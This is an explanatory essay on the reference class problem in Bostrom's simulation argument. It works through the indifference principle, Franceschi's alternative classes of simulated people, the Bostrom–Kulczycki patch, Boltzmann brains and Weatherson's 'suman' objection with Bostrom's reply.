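# The reference class problem in Bostrom's simulation argument

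## What is the simulation argument, and why does it need a reference class?

The simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) made in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, is that at least one of the following is true: almost no civilisations at our level of development reach technological maturity; almost no mature civilisations run detailed computer simulations of their own past; or almost all people with our kind of experiences live inside such simulations. He added that anyone who knew the third claim to be true should be almost certain of being simulated. That inference goes from a fact about a population to a belief about one of its members, so it depends on which population one counts. Philosophers call this population the reference class, and the difficulty of saying who belongs to it is the reference class problem.

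### Counting simulated people

Bostrom assumes that a computer can have conscious experiences if it runs the right program, a premise from the philosophy of mind that he calls substrate-independence. His argument requires only that experiences arise when a computer copies the workings of a human brain in fine enough detail, for example down to each synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes signals to another. The premise need not be a necessary truth, and it does not imply that every program that behaves like a human is conscious. Bostrom does not argue for it, and a reader who thinks that only living tissue can be conscious can reject the argument at this point.

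Bostrom also estimates the computing power a simulation would need. He puts the human brain at 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. The lower figure is scaled up from a piece of the retina whose function engineers have reproduced, and the higher one is based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. Simulating the surroundings adds little, because they need only enough detail to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything wrong. Simulators can leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in the view through an electron microscope when somebody looks. Bostrom multiplies the brain estimates by 100 billion people, 50 years each and 30 million seconds a year, and gets 10^33 to 10^36 operations for the whole mental history of humankind. (The factors actually give about ten times that, but the difference is too small to matter here.) A computer with the mass of a large planet, built using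 known designs, could perform about 10^42 operations per second, enough to run a million human histories every second at the higher total. Bostrom calls one such run an ancestor-simulation.

The rest is counting. Let f_P be the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach maturity, which for Bostrom means having most of the technology that physical law and the available resources allow. Let f_I be the fraction of mature civilisations that want to run ancestor-simulations and have the means, and N_I the average number that each of these runs. For every unsimulated history there are then, on average, f_P × f_I × N_I simulated ones. If every history contains the same average number of people, that number cancels, and the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who are simulated is

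f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

The assumption of equal numbers turned out to be faulty, and Bostrom and Kulczycki patched the argument in 2011.

Suppose that one civilisation in ten reaches maturity (f_P = 0.1), that one mature civilisation in a hundred runs ancestor-simulations (f_I = 0.01), and that each of those runs a million of them (N_I = 1,000,000). The product is 1,000, so f_sim is 1000/1001, or about 99.9 per cent. It is this high even though f_P and f_I are small, because N_I is so large. To bring f_sim down to one half with the same N_I, f_P × f_I would have to fall to one in a million, so at least one of the two fractions would have to be one in a thousand or smaller. A single planet-sized computer could run a million simulations in one second. Bostrom therefore concludes that at least one of three propositions is true: f_P is close to 0, f_I is close to 0,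 or f_sim is close to 1.

### The further step

Somebody with a complete census of the universe could check all three parts of the disjunction without knowing who they were. SIM stands for the hypothesis "I am a simulated person", and Cr stands for credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Bostrom uses a separate step to draw a conclusion about an individual. He holds that if f_sim is close to 1, then one's credence in SIM should be close to 1. In Mindscape's *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he said that "the anthropic stuff comes in only in this third, last step". Anthropic reasoning is reasoning about evidence that depends on who is there to observe it.

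Bostrom's own summaries conflate the two claims. In the abstract of the 2003 paper, the last part of the disjunction is that we are almost certainly living in a simulation, while in the body it is only that f_sim is close to 1. The reference class dispute is about the step from the second claim to the first. Birch (2013) points out in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism* that Bostrom's case for this step is independent of his case for the disjunction, so a reader can accept all the arithmetic and still deny that it has any bearing on whether they are simulated.

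Bostrom defends both the disjunction and the step, but he has never concluded from them that we are simulated. In 2003 he thought it sensible to spread credence roughly evenly over the three possibilities, which leaves about a third for SIM. Tierney (2007), in *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy's Couch*, wrote in the New York Times that, given one reasonable assumption of Bostrom's, it was "almost a mathematical certainty" that we live in somebody's simulation, though Bostrom's own figure, offered as a gut feeling, was 20 per cent. When Anthony Brueckner also read him as arguing that we should believe ourselves simulated, Bostrom (2009) replied in *The Simulation Argument*, "I believe that we are probably not simulated." On his web guide to the debate, also called *The Simulation Argument*, he notes that he does not accept, as his critic Brian Weatherson does, that simulated people far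 outnumber unsimulated ones.

In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) now gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" and declines to name a number, partly because doing so would suggest false precision. He sees no very strong evidence for or against any of the three possibilities. A fifth or a third would count as substantial, so his current view is compatible with what he wrote before, though he no longer adds that we are probably not simulated.

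Someone who accepts the whole argument cannot both expect our descendants to run great numbers of ancestor-simulations and be confident that they themselves are not simulated. If they have a credence of 0.7 that civilisations almost never mature or almost never run such simulations, they must give at least 0.3 to the possibility that nearly everyone like us is simulated. Under the further step, they must then assign nearly all of that 0.3 to SIM.

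### The bland indifference principle

The rule behind the step is what Bostrom calls the bland indifference principle:

Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Supposing that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences are simulated, one's credence in being simulated should be x. This rule applies only to someone with no information suggesting that their own experiences are more or less likely than other human-type experiences to belong to a simulated person.

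Bostrom applies the principle to two cases. In the easier case, all the minds in question have exactly the same experiences and information as one's own, so nobody could tell which of them they are. In the harder case, the minds are alike only in being typically human, and each has its own experiences. Bostrom maintains that the principle still holds here, as long as one has no information about which minds are simulated. The simulation argument depends on the harder case because an ancestor-simulation would contain many people who are not duplicates of anyone now reading about it.

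Bostrom supports it mainly with an analogy from genetics. Suppose that x per cent of the population carry a certain sequence in their "junk DNA", that nobody could notice any effect of the sequence without a gene test, and that it has no known correlation with anything observable. A person who has not taken the test should then have a credence of x per cent in being a carrier. This holds even though carriers and non-carriers have different minds, since their minds differ only as any two people's do. Bostrom says that the same reasoning applies to being simulated. The analogy shows that the minds need not be exactly alike. It is weaker on the point about correlations, because geneticists can check whether carriers live differently from non-carriers, whereas nobody has a sample of simulated lives to compare with unsimulated ones.

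He also asks what would happen if everybody bet on whether they were simulated. If nearly all people are simulated, nearly everyone would win by following the principle and lose by betting the other way. In 2019 the podcaster Joe Rogan objected that we may be living before anyone has built the simulations. Bostrom gave the same kind of reply, that we may be, but if everyone with our kind of experiences guessed that they came early, almost all of them would be wrong. Both arguments take for granted who counts as "everyone", and adding or removing a large group of bettors may change which bet wins.

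Finally, Bostrom imagines worlds in which 98 per cent of people are simulated, then 99, then 99.9, and so on. At 100 per cent, each person can deduce that they are simulated, so their credence that they are simulated must be 1. It would be odd if credence did not rise towards 1 as the percentage increased. This counts against anyone whose credence would not change until everyone was simulated, but it does not by itself determine how fast credence should rise. If x is the fraction of people who are simulated, a rule that set credence at x^1000 would also reach 1 at 100 per cent, but would give only about 0.37 at 99.9 per cent. Nobody has a motive for using such a rule, but the reason for preferring Bostrom's rule, which sets credence equal to x, has to come from the gene analogy or the bets.

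Bostrom calls the principle bland because it covers only hypotheses about which observer one is. A broader rule, to split credence evenly among any hypotheses one cannot decide between, gives contradictory answers when the same possibilities are divided in different ways, as in Bertrand's paradox about choosing a chord of a circle at random. Weatherson denies that any reading of Bostrom's principle supports the conclusion.

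### Why it is weaker than the doomsday argument

The doomsday argument, which Bostrom traces to the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie, was already known in 2003. Like the simulation argument, it draws large conclusions from counting people. It is easiest to follow with two urns. One holds balls numbered 1 to 10, the other holds balls numbered 1 to a million, and a coin toss decides which urn is on the table. Someone draws ball number 7. That ball is far more likely to come from the small urn, so the urn on the table is almost certainly the small one.

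The same reasoning applies to people instead of balls. In the example Bostrom gave Carroll, the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and ordinary evidence about wars and asteroids gives the smaller total a probability of 10 per cent. About 100 billion humans have been born so far. If we treat our place in the birth order as a random draw from all humans who will ever live, that place is a thousand times more likely under the smaller total, whose probability then rises from 10 per cent to about 99 per cent.

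Bostrom doubts that the doomsday argument is sound, so he has to show that his own argument does not share its premise. He answers that the doomsday argument requires people to treat themselves as random members of all humanity, past and future, even though they know they live in the early twenty-first century. The bland indifference principle is for people who do not know which group they are in, and people can look up the date but not whether they are simulated. The doomsday reasoner also uses their own position to infer how many people there will be, while the bland indifference principle takes a value of f_sim as given and does not help determine whether that value is correct.

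This seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves Bostrom with less support for the bland principle. He has also said that the principle follows from the self-sampling assumption, a much stronger principle that he defended in his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). It says that one should think of oneself as a random draw from some reference class. If that class includes all humans ever, the assumption yields the doomsday argument, and in the interview he was reluctant to embrace it in that form. A weak principle can be true even if a stronger one that implies it is false, but then the support for the bland principle has to come from the gene example and the betting argument.

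### The reference class

*Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2024) illustrates the reasoning with a smoker who knows that one smoker in fifteen develops lung cancer. With no other information, the smoker would put their own chance at 1/15. They do have other information, but none of it is particularly relevant, so their chance is still about 1/15. This reasoning relies on a reference class (smokers), a frequency within it (one in fifteen), a judgement about what to think if one knew nothing else, and the claim that whatever else one knows makes little difference.

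The argument that we are simulated has the same structure. The class is all people, and the frequency is the supposedly high proportion of them who are simulated. The bland indifference principle gives the credence for someone with no other evidence. The last claim is that our remaining evidence is not strong evidence against our being simulated. Thomas calls this the classic argument and adds that Bostrom does not endorse it, since Bostrom does not assert that the proportion is high.

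"Smokers" is too broad a reference class for a smoker who is twenty-five or whose parents both died of lung cancer. They can move to a narrower class, such as smokers with that family history, but they may not know the frequency for that group. Thomas accepts that the class is a matter of stipulation, and that one may choose whichever is convenient, provided that one knows the frequency in it and has little relevant evidence left over. Meeting the second requirement can make the first harder to meet, and Thomas's own argument uses a much narrower class than all people.

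In other anthropic problems, the choice of reference class alone can decide the answer. The doomsday argument stops working if the class excludes people of the far future because they differ too much from us. Too narrow a class also causes trouble. In a big enough universe, some observers will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin and others as 3.1, whatever the true average is. Suppose an astronomer measures 2.7 and counts only observers in exactly the same state of mind. Everyone in that class saw 2.7 whether the true average is 2.7 or 3.1, so the measurement favours neither theory. Bostrom takes this to show that the class is too narrow, but Carroll was willing to accept the result.

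*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) concludes that the choice of class does not affect substantive conclusions if the class is large enough for the question. Even with a large enough class, the simulation argument must still account for what people know about their own situation. Suppose there are a thousand simulated people for each unsimulated one, and every simulated person lives in the Bronze Age. Counting all humans gives a 1000/1001 probability of being simulated. But a person with a telephone can't be any of the simulated people, so their credence in being simulated should be zero. They can reach zero by starting with a narrow class, or by starting with a wide one and then taking the telephone into account.

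Bostrom's phrase "human-type experiences" limits the reference class to conscious beings but leaves open how broadly or narrowly to draw it. He allows that some simulations might contain one fully simulated person among "shadow-people", who are detailed enough to fool that person but may have no experiences. Such figures would not count in f_sim. (He thinks these solitary simulations matter little, since they would have to outnumber ancestor-simulations by about 100 billion to one before most simulated people lived in them.) It is reasonable to define the class by experiences rather than physical makeup, because people can use a class only if they know they belong to it, and the argument puts in doubt whether they have biological brains. But experiences can be grouped finely or coarsely. In the FAQ, Bostrom considers that simulators may take more interest in world-famous people than in others.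 Famous people would then have an extra reason to think they are simulated, and a single fraction for all human-type experiences would be too low for them, though he calls this reasoning murky. Other simulated people might have lives and worlds nothing like those of the simulators' ancestors. Bostrom says he built the argument on ancestor-simulations because the method is more solid there, and that it is less clear whether any principle of indifference holds across observers who differ so much.

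## Which simulated and unsimulated people should be counted?

Critics can dispute which simulated and which unsimulated people should count toward f_sim. Simulators could make very different kinds of people, and it is not obvious that all of them should be counted. In *The Simulation Argument and the Reference Class Problem*, the philosopher Paul Franceschi (2016) applied the argument to three kinds of simulation that Bostrom did not have in mind. He concluded that the alarming result depends on Bostrom's choice of reference class.

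### Franceschi's three classes

Bostrom's simulated people do not know that they are simulated. Franceschi's first alternative is people who are simulated just as well but do know it. He thinks they may be the larger group, partly because simulators might consider it wrong to deceive conscious beings about what they are, and partly because very intelligent simulated people would probably find out anyway. He also suspects that a perfect simulation of unaware people is a contradiction, since the simulators would have to limit the inhabitants' intelligence, which would make the copy unfaithful.

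His second class is imperfect simulations. These are excellent, but scientists living in one could discover that it was artificial after, say, ten years of research. Imperfect simulations need less computing power than perfect ones, so simulators could run more of them.

The third class, immersion-simulations, extends the virtual reality that therapists already use to treat phobias. A future user would enter a simulated world as a person from the past, or as their younger self, and would believe that life was their real one until the session ended.

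Franceschi separates three conclusions that Bostrom's argument runs together, and checks each of them against each class:

| Class of simulated people | They far outnumber unsimulated people | We are probably among them | We are deceived about what we are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware (Bostrom's) | yes | yes | yes |
| Aware | yes | no | no |
| In imperfect simulations | yes | no | no |
| In immersion-simulations | yes | yes, at times | no |

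Only the first row has a disturbing outcome. Franceschi finds nothing in the argument that favours that row over the others, so he calls Bostrom's choice arbitrary. He says most people would put the probability of being simulated at about zero before hearing the argument, and Bostrom raises it to about a third. Franceschi thinks the argument no longer conflicts with people's initial intuition once the worrying scenario is considered alongside several harmless ones.

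But our own evidence gives us a reason to prefer the first row to the second. In his 2005 reply to Weatherson, Bostrom used the examples of simulated people who wear black trench coats and simulated people who can see a notice that they are simulated. In the FAQ, the notice is a pop-up window that reads "YOU ARE LIVING IN A COMPUTER SIMULATION". Someone who sees no such window cannot be one of the people who do, however many of them there are.

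Suppose that for every unsimulated person there are 1,000 simulated people who do not know they are simulated and a million who do. A person who does not know whether they are simulated can exclude the million. That leaves 1,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one and a credence in SIM of 1000/1001, the same as if the aware people had never been made. Franceschi partly concedes this in a footnote, where he treats a world containing both kinds of simulated people as equivalent to Bostrom's, because large numbers of unaware people are enough to cause the worry. His reassurance therefore holds only if simulators make very few unaware people. This prediction about simulators is close to Bostrom's second proposition, and the ethical objection to deceiving people is some evidence for it, but it does not make the choice of reference class arbitrary.

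In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers counts beings whose experiences are roughly like his own and who share all the major "sim signs" and "nonsim signs", meaning features of experience that bear on whether one is simulated. This definition excludes beings who know they are simulated, because that knowledge is about as strong a sim sign as there could be.

The other two rows are less clear than Franceschi's table suggests. He says we know that we are not in an imperfect simulation, but in his own example the flaw takes ten years of research to find. Until somebody finds it, the inhabitants have no more reason for suspicion than we have, so they belong in the count. Immersed users believe the simulated life is real while it lasts, so they are also deceived, even if only briefly. Franceschi also counts immersions rather than people, though one user might go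 through hundreds. And if a user's experiences still come from a biological brain, that user is an unsimulated person in a simulated environment.

Franceschi anticipates the objection that he has changed the problem. He replies that he has kept the structure of the argument, and he cites Bostrom's remark that enormous numbers of brains in vats would serve as well as computer simulations. Brains in vats would serve, but only because they could have all the evidence that we have, which people who know they are simulated could not have.

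### How much detail a simulated person needs

The detail of a simulation's minds affects the count differently from the detail of its surroundings. A simulated mind too coarse to have experiences does not count, though Bostrom leaves open whether a simulation less detailed than a synapse-level copy of the brain would be enough for experience.

A simulation's surroundings only have to convince the people in them. In the FAQ, Bostrom argues that a given amount of computing power could run many more simplified simulations than complete ones, so we are probably not in a complete one even if such simulations are possible. He compares simulations with dreams, which usually convince dreamers even though they have plenty of experience of being awake. A simulated person may never have known any other world. If someone did notice a fault, the simulators could edit that person's brain or rerun the simulation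 from an earlier point. Simplifying the surroundings reduces the computing power needed for each simulated person, so simulators could create more people.

Simulators might also save computation by simulating one conscious person surrounded by "shadow-people", who act like people but are not conscious. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom doubted that this would save much, and he was not sure that anything could behave exactly like a person without being conscious. An ancestor-simulation contains about 100 billion people, so he calculated that single-mind simulations would have to outnumber ancestor-simulations by about 100 billion to one for most simulated people to be in them.

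Limits on computing power alone do not rule out that ratio. Bostrom estimates that nearly all the computation in an ancestor-simulation goes to simulating brains, so the same computing power could simulate close to 100 billion solitary lives, minus whatever the shadow-people and scenery require each time. Whether solitary people are rare therefore depends mainly on what simulators want to study or enjoy. This matters a good deal to anyone wondering whether their friends are conscious, but much less to SIM, because a solitary person still counts as a simulated person.

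### Simulations inside simulations

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that simulated civilisations might mature and run ancestor-simulations of their own. In a 2008 article, Brueckner objected that a simulated person can only seem to build a computer, just as a brain in a vat makes nothing when it has the experience of making another brain in a vat. If so, simulated people cannot add more simulated people to the count.

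In his 2009 reply, Bostrom called the comparison with a hallucinating brain misleading, because dreaming about writing a program does not run it. A computer, however, can run a virtual machine, a program that does the work of a computer, and the virtual machine can run other programs, including further virtual machines. The physical computer at the bottom performs all of these computations. If a simulated programmer writes and runs a simulation of a brain, the physical computer performs that computation too. According to Bostrom, Brueckner did not challenge the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and on that assumption the simulated person is as conscious as the programmer. Bostrom's argument is the stronger one, because the count depends only on whether the computation happens, not on whether the programmer's machine is called a real computer.

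The simulation argument depends little on the outcome, though. Bostrom pointed out that he had written that simulated civilisations "may" run simulations, not that they "will", as Brueckner quoted him. He also doubts that nesting would increase the total. The unsimulated civilisation supplies all the computing power, and it may choose to run fewer simulations if each one needs more power because its inhabitants run simulations too. The planet-sized computer could run a million human histories a second even if none of the simulated people ran simulations.

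*Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016), a post on Sean Carroll's blog, raises a different difficulty about nesting. An audience member at a conference had remarked to Chalmers that a simulated civilisation has less computing power than the one simulating it, so its own simulations must be coarser. If most simulated people live at the lowest levels, the typical simulated person inhabits a world too coarse to support further simulations, whereas we tend to assume that ours can support them. Bostrom now suggests something similar in the FAQ. Simulators could stop simulated civilisations from using too much computing power, in which case most civilisations would be simulated and would never run simulations of their own, unless the unsimulated world allows infinite computation. A reader who expects our descendants to run ancestor-simulations would then be expecting our civilisation to differ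 from most simulated ones.

Thomas reads Brueckner as making a second objection, that nobody can assign a probability to the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people. Someone could accept this objection to the counting without rejecting the bland indifference principle.

### The mistake about unsimulated people

Bostrom's original formula omits the number of people per history, on the assumption that simulated histories are as populous as the average unsimulated one. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) showed in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* that this assumption may be false. An ancestor-simulation copies only the part of a simulating civilisation's history from before the civilisation matured. If such civilisations mature after unusually few people have lived, the simulated histories will contain unusually few people.

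Take a universe with two civilisations. In one, 900 people live and the civilisation dies out without running any simulations. In the other, 50 people live before it reaches maturity, and it then simulates its history once. Half of all civilisations mature, and each mature one runs one simulation on average, so the formula gives

f_sim = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1) = 1/3

There are 50 simulated people and 950 unsimulated ones, so the true fraction of people who are simulated is 50/1000, or 5 per cent. The formula uses the average population of 475 for the simulated history, although only 50 people live in it.

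If the population gap between civilisations that mature and those that don't is large enough, Bostrom's three-part disjunction can be false. Suppose that 99 civilisations, each with 50 people, mature and run a thousand ancestor-simulations apiece, while one other civilisation, with a billion people, never matures. Almost all civilisations mature and all the mature ones run simulations, yet fewer than 5 million people are simulated and over a billion are not. All three of Bostrom's propositions are then false.

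The first repair adds the assumption that civilisations which never run many simulations do not have astronomically more people before maturity than those which do. Bostrom and Kulczycki allow the average numbers to differ by a factor of a million. If simulating civilisations average 100 billion people before maturity, the others would have to average more than 100 million billion to violate the assumption. To reach that total, a civilisation with 20 billion people alive at a time would have to survive for five million generations, or about 100 million years, without maturing.

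To see how the repair works, suppose that a simulating civilisation is one that runs at least a trillion ancestor-simulations. A single planet-sized computer could do this in about twelve days. Let r be the number of other civilisations for each simulating one. For each simulated history there is then one trillionth of a simulating civilisation's own past, plus the others' people, who amount to at most r million such pasts for every trillion simulated ones. If less than 99 per cent of all people are simulated, the unsimulated must number more than 1/99 of the simulated:

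1 + 1,000,000 × r > 1,000,000,000,000 / 99

So r must be more than 10,100. If at least 99 of those other civilisations matured, then at most one mature civilisation in a hundred runs simulations on this scale, and Bostrom's second proposition is true. If fewer than 99 matured, then at least 99 per cent of all civilisations never mature, and his first proposition is true. If neither proposition is true, at least 99 per cent of people are simulated.

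The drawback is that "a significant number" of simulations now means a trillion, so a civilisation that ran a billion and stopped would count as one that declined to simulate. In *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, Wehr (2017) complained that both repairs owe much of their impressiveness to vague words for size. He also found errors in both when he formalised them in logic. He corrected the errors, but judged the resulting arguments much less impressive than they had first appeared.

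The second repair changes whom to count. People know roughly where they stand in their own history, even if they do not know whether that history is simulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki take the invention of the first processor with a clock speed of at least 1 MHz as a landmark. The person born closest in time to it has a "computer age birth rank" of 1, the next closest has rank 2, and so on. Suppose yours is one billion. Any history that includes the invention and at least a billion births contains exactly one person with that rank, however long it lasts, so long histories no longer outweigh short ones.

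Suppose both civilisations in the small example above invent the processor, and we count only people with rank 20. Two of them are in unsimulated histories and one is in the simulated history, so the simulated fraction is 1/3. The original formula gives the right answer for this narrower class because each history contributes one person to it.

Bostrom and Kulczycki allow any fact about one's own position to replace this landmark, provided that the people it is true of appear in a substantial share of the histories that lead to simulations, and are not vastly more numerous, on average, in the histories that do not. One must also have no further information showing that one is unsimulated. Nobody has the information in their example, but it illustrates what would count. If we knew that civilisations always begin simulating within a year of their first 1 MHz processor, and that they shut down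 any simulated civilisation that has not caught up within a few simulated years, we would have evidence that we are not simulated, because we have had such processors for decades and still cannot run ancestor-simulations.

They mention a third repair in a note but do not rely on it, because it assumes that the doomsday argument is sound. If we are random members of a class that includes people in mature civilisations, that argument makes early extinction, Bostrom's first proposition, more probable. If the class leaves those people out, the argument suggests that few histories contain vastly more people before maturity than have already been born in ours, which supports the assumption behind the first repair.

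Both main repairs concern people who live before their civilisation matures. Chalmers argues in the *Online Appendices for Reality+* that these are not the only unsimulated people with experiences like ours. A mature civilisation might re-enact human history with living people on another planet, or build robots with human-type experiences. If it made enough of them, most people like us would be unsimulated even though simulations were common. Limits on physical resources make this unlikely, since simulated people should take fewer resources than bodies and planets, but Chalmers regards that as a substantive extra assumption. He is less concerned about simulators who copy only part of a history, because he expects this to change the figures by at most a couple of orders of magnitude. Other kinds of simulation that contain people like us would only raise the fraction of such people who are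 simulated.

### Randomly formed brains

Some cosmological models predict a much larger group of unsimulated minds. In a universe that lasts indefinitely, random motions of particles will very rarely form a working brain with false memories, long after the last planet has decayed. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains, and given enough time they outnumber everyone else. Crawford (2013), in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, used them to build an argument with the same structure as the argument that we are simulated. If most minds with experiences like mine are Boltzmann brains, then I am probably one too. The two arguments conflict because I can't be both a simulated person and a Boltzmann brain.

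In his web guide, Bostrom answers that the cosmology may be wrong rather than the reasoning. He notes that cosmologists now mostly use the problem to reject models in which freak observers outnumber ordinary ones. They have good reason to, because a brain that formed by chance has memories of telescopes and measurements that also formed by chance, so anyone who believed such a model would lose their grounds for believing it.

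A critic could use the same argument against simulations and reject any forecast in which most people like us are simulated. But rejecting all such forecasts means accepting one of Bostrom's first two propositions, so it would not refute him. It would also be harder to justify, because a simulated person's memories need not be random, and the simulators may have copied the relevant science from their own world.

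One can also exclude freak observers by definition and ask how likely one is to be simulated, given that one is not a freak observer. This is a reasonable question, but its answer is one's final credence in SIM only if one has already ruled out freak observers. No choice of reference class would answer Crawford's second objection, which is that evidence for the existence of simulated people, or of freak observers, is no reason to think that one is among them.

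## Can the indifference principle be stated so that it supports the conclusion?

Even if everyone agrees on whom to count and that more than 90 per cent of those people are simulated, deriving a credence in SIM from that figure still requires the bland indifference principle. In *Are You a Sim?*, Brian Weatherson (2003) accepts that simulated people will probably come to outnumber unsimulated ones by a wide margin, and attacks only the use of this principle. He distinguishes four readings of it and argues that none can support the conclusion.

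### Weatherson's four readings

Bostrom's rule is about one property, being simulated. But his defences of it, such as the gene example, work by putting some other property in its place, so Weatherson takes them to rest on a general rule that Bostrom never states:

Cr(I have F | a fraction x of people have F) = x, for any property F

Weatherson tests the rule on Rat, an imaginary person who is much like us but perfectly rational. The simulation argument needs a conclusion about Rat's present credences, which take account of everything she knows.

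If the rule governs Rat's present credences about every property, it is false, as Bostrom agrees. Rat may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and still be confident that she does, because she knows something about her own tastes.

An obvious repair is to limit the rule to cases where Rat does not know whether she has the property. Weatherson refutes this second version with an invented property. Last night Rat stubbed her toe while listening to bootleg recordings of the Go-Betweens, watching baseball, drinking vodka, rocking in her chair and thinking about the simulation argument. Let C be the property of having had an experience almost exactly like that. Rat knows she has C and is nearly certain nobody else does. Weatherson then defines a "suman" as either an unsimulated person with C or a simulated person without C.

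Since almost nobody has C, nearly all simulated people are sumans and nearly all unsimulated people are not. The fraction of people who are sumans is therefore very close to f_sim. If Rat knows that f_sim is above 0.9, she can take the fraction of sumans to be above 0.85. She does not know whether she is simulated, so she does not know whether she is a suman either, and the rule applies to both properties. It gives her a credence above 0.9 in being simulated and above 0.85 in being a suman. Her credence in being both must then be more than

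0.9 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.75

But a simulated suman is by definition a person without C. The second version would require Rat to be more than 75 per cent confident that she lacks a property she knows she has, so it is false too.

One might reply that Rat does know something relevant to whether she is a suman, namely that she has C. The third version therefore excludes any property F for which Rat knows that if she has F, she also has some more specific property. This excludes being a suman, because Rat knows that if she is a suman, she is an unsimulated one. But it also excludes being simulated, because she knows that if she is simulated, she is a simulated person with C, so the rule no longer applies to SIM.

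Weatherson thinks every purely formal restriction will fail in this way. He takes the point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the colour "grue" (roughly, green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue) to show that logical form alone does not determine which generalisations our observations support. "Suman" looks artificial because its definition mentions C. But someone who grew up with the word "suman" could define an unsimulated person as "a suman with C or a non-suman without C", and to them "unsimulated" would look artificial.

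The fourth version applies the rule only to Rat's prior credences, the ones she should have before she takes any evidence about herself into account. Weatherson finds this version reasonable and thinks it may be what Bostrom had in mind. But to reach Rat's present credences, Bostrom also needs the premise that all of her evidence is probabilistically independent of whether she is simulated, meaning that learning it should not change her credence that she is simulated.

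Weatherson sees little reason to believe this premise. Rat's evidence leaves open whether she is simulated, but this doesn't establish the premise, because the same evidence leaves open whether she is a suman, and it can't be independent of both. For someone who knows she has C, being a suman is the same as being unsimulated. So if Rat's credence in SIM stays above 0.9 when she learns C, her credence in being a suman must fall from above 0.85 to below 0.1. Checking her experiences one at a time isn't enough either. If two fair coins are tossed, learning that either one landed heads doesn't help in guessing whether they match, but learning that both did shows that they match.

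He suspects that the premise seems plausible because of a simple fallacy. We have no reason to think C more or less likely for a simulated person than for an unsimulated one, but that doesn't give us a reason to think it equally likely for both. If it did, the same reasoning would also show that C is equally likely for sumans and non-sumans, and the two results contradict each other.

### Bostrom's reply

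Bostrom replied in 2005 that Weatherson had misread the principle, which gives the credence one should have in SIM on the supposition that f_sim = x, before considering other evidence. Similarly, if all you know about a ball is that it came from an urn in which nine balls in ten are white, your credence that it is white should be 0.9. Someone who has glimpsed the ball should have a different credence, but that is no objection to the rule.

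On this reading, the suman example does not refute the rule. Before Rat takes C into account, she can consistently have a credence of 0.9 in being simulated and nearly 0.9 in being a suman, because at that stage she should think it very unlikely that she has C. She contradicts herself only if she keeps both credences after learning that she has C.

Bostrom also needs less independence than Weatherson's second premise demands, because the independence has to hold only given a value of f_sim. Evidence may still bear on SIM by bearing on f_sim. If engineers discovered that computers could never be much faster than they are now, Rat should expect fewer simulated people and lower her credence in SIM, but her credence in SIM supposing that f_sim is 0.9 need not change.

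The indifference principle also has to hold only roughly. Suppose that f_sim is 0.999 and that Rat's evidence is twice as likely for an unsimulated person as for a simulated one. The odds that she is simulated fall from 999:1 to about 500:1, and her credence falls from 0.999 to 0.998. To lower it to one half, her evidence would have to be 999 times as likely for an unsimulated person. This is a strong reply when f_sim is extremely high, as Bostrom's estimates of computing power suggest it would be if mature civilisations ran simulations at all. The reply is weaker when f_sim is 0.9, because evidence only nine times as likely for an unsimulated person would lower her credence to one half.

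Simulators might prefer interesting lives, in which case the fairly dull lives most of us lead would be some evidence that we are not simulated. Bostrom replied that considerations of this kind are "at best weak and speculative". Thomas agrees, and adds that simulators may run a whole world, dull lives included, for the sake of the interesting people in it. The preference would matter more if simulators mostly made solitary people, or small groups surrounded by unconscious figures, because they would then have no need to simulate dull lives.

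Even a strong preference for simulating interesting lives might not change much. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated people for each unsimulated one, and dull lives make up 90 per cent of unsimulated lives but only 9 per cent of simulated ones. Among people with dull lives, the simulated would still outnumber the unsimulated by 100 to 1.

### A world of 100 people

An invented case shows how much the indifference rule contributes and what has to come from elsewhere. Of 100 people, 90 are simulated, and exactly one of the 100 has C. Rat knows this, but at first she does not know which of the 100 she is. She also does not know whether the person with C is simulated.

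| | The person with C is simulated | The person with C is unsimulated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of simulated people | 90 | 90 |
| Number of sumans | 89 | 91 |
| Rat's credence in SIM before she learns that she has C | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rat's credence in SIM afterwards | 1 | 0 |

Under the indifference rule, Rat gives each of the 100 people a credence of 1/100 of being her. Her credence in SIM is then 0.9 in each column, and so 0.9 overall, as Bostrom's principle requires. Each column contains exactly one person with C, so learning that she has C gives her no reason to favour one column over the other. Her new credence in SIM equals her earlier credence that the person with C is simulated.

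The indifference rule does not determine her starting credence that C fell to a simulated person. If she treats C as falling at random among the 100 people, that credence is 0.9, and learning C changes nothing. Her credence in being a suman drops from 0.892 to 0.1, and no contradiction arises. But she could instead start with a credence of 0.5 or 0.1 that C fell to a simulated person and still obey the rule, since it only spreads her credence over the people within each column.

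So Weatherson is right that Bostrom needs a further premise about how experiences are distributed between simulated and unsimulated people, but this premise is hard to deny for an experience like Rat's. To have a credence of 0.5 in SIM, she would have to think a given unsimulated person was nine times as likely as a given simulated person to have had such an evening, and for a credence of 0.1, 81 times as likely. It is hard to see what could justify either figure for vodka and a stubbed toe. Bostrom's assumption is more doubtful for evidence that simulators might care about, such as being famous or close to inventing ancestor-simulations.

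The *Online Appendices for Reality+* offer a different way to avoid the problem. Chalmers first applies the rule only to what he calls "me-like" beings, whose experiences are exactly the same as his own. In Rat's case, every me-like being has C. Within that group, "suman" just means "unsimulated", so the fractions of simulated people and sumans add up to 1 and no contradiction arises.

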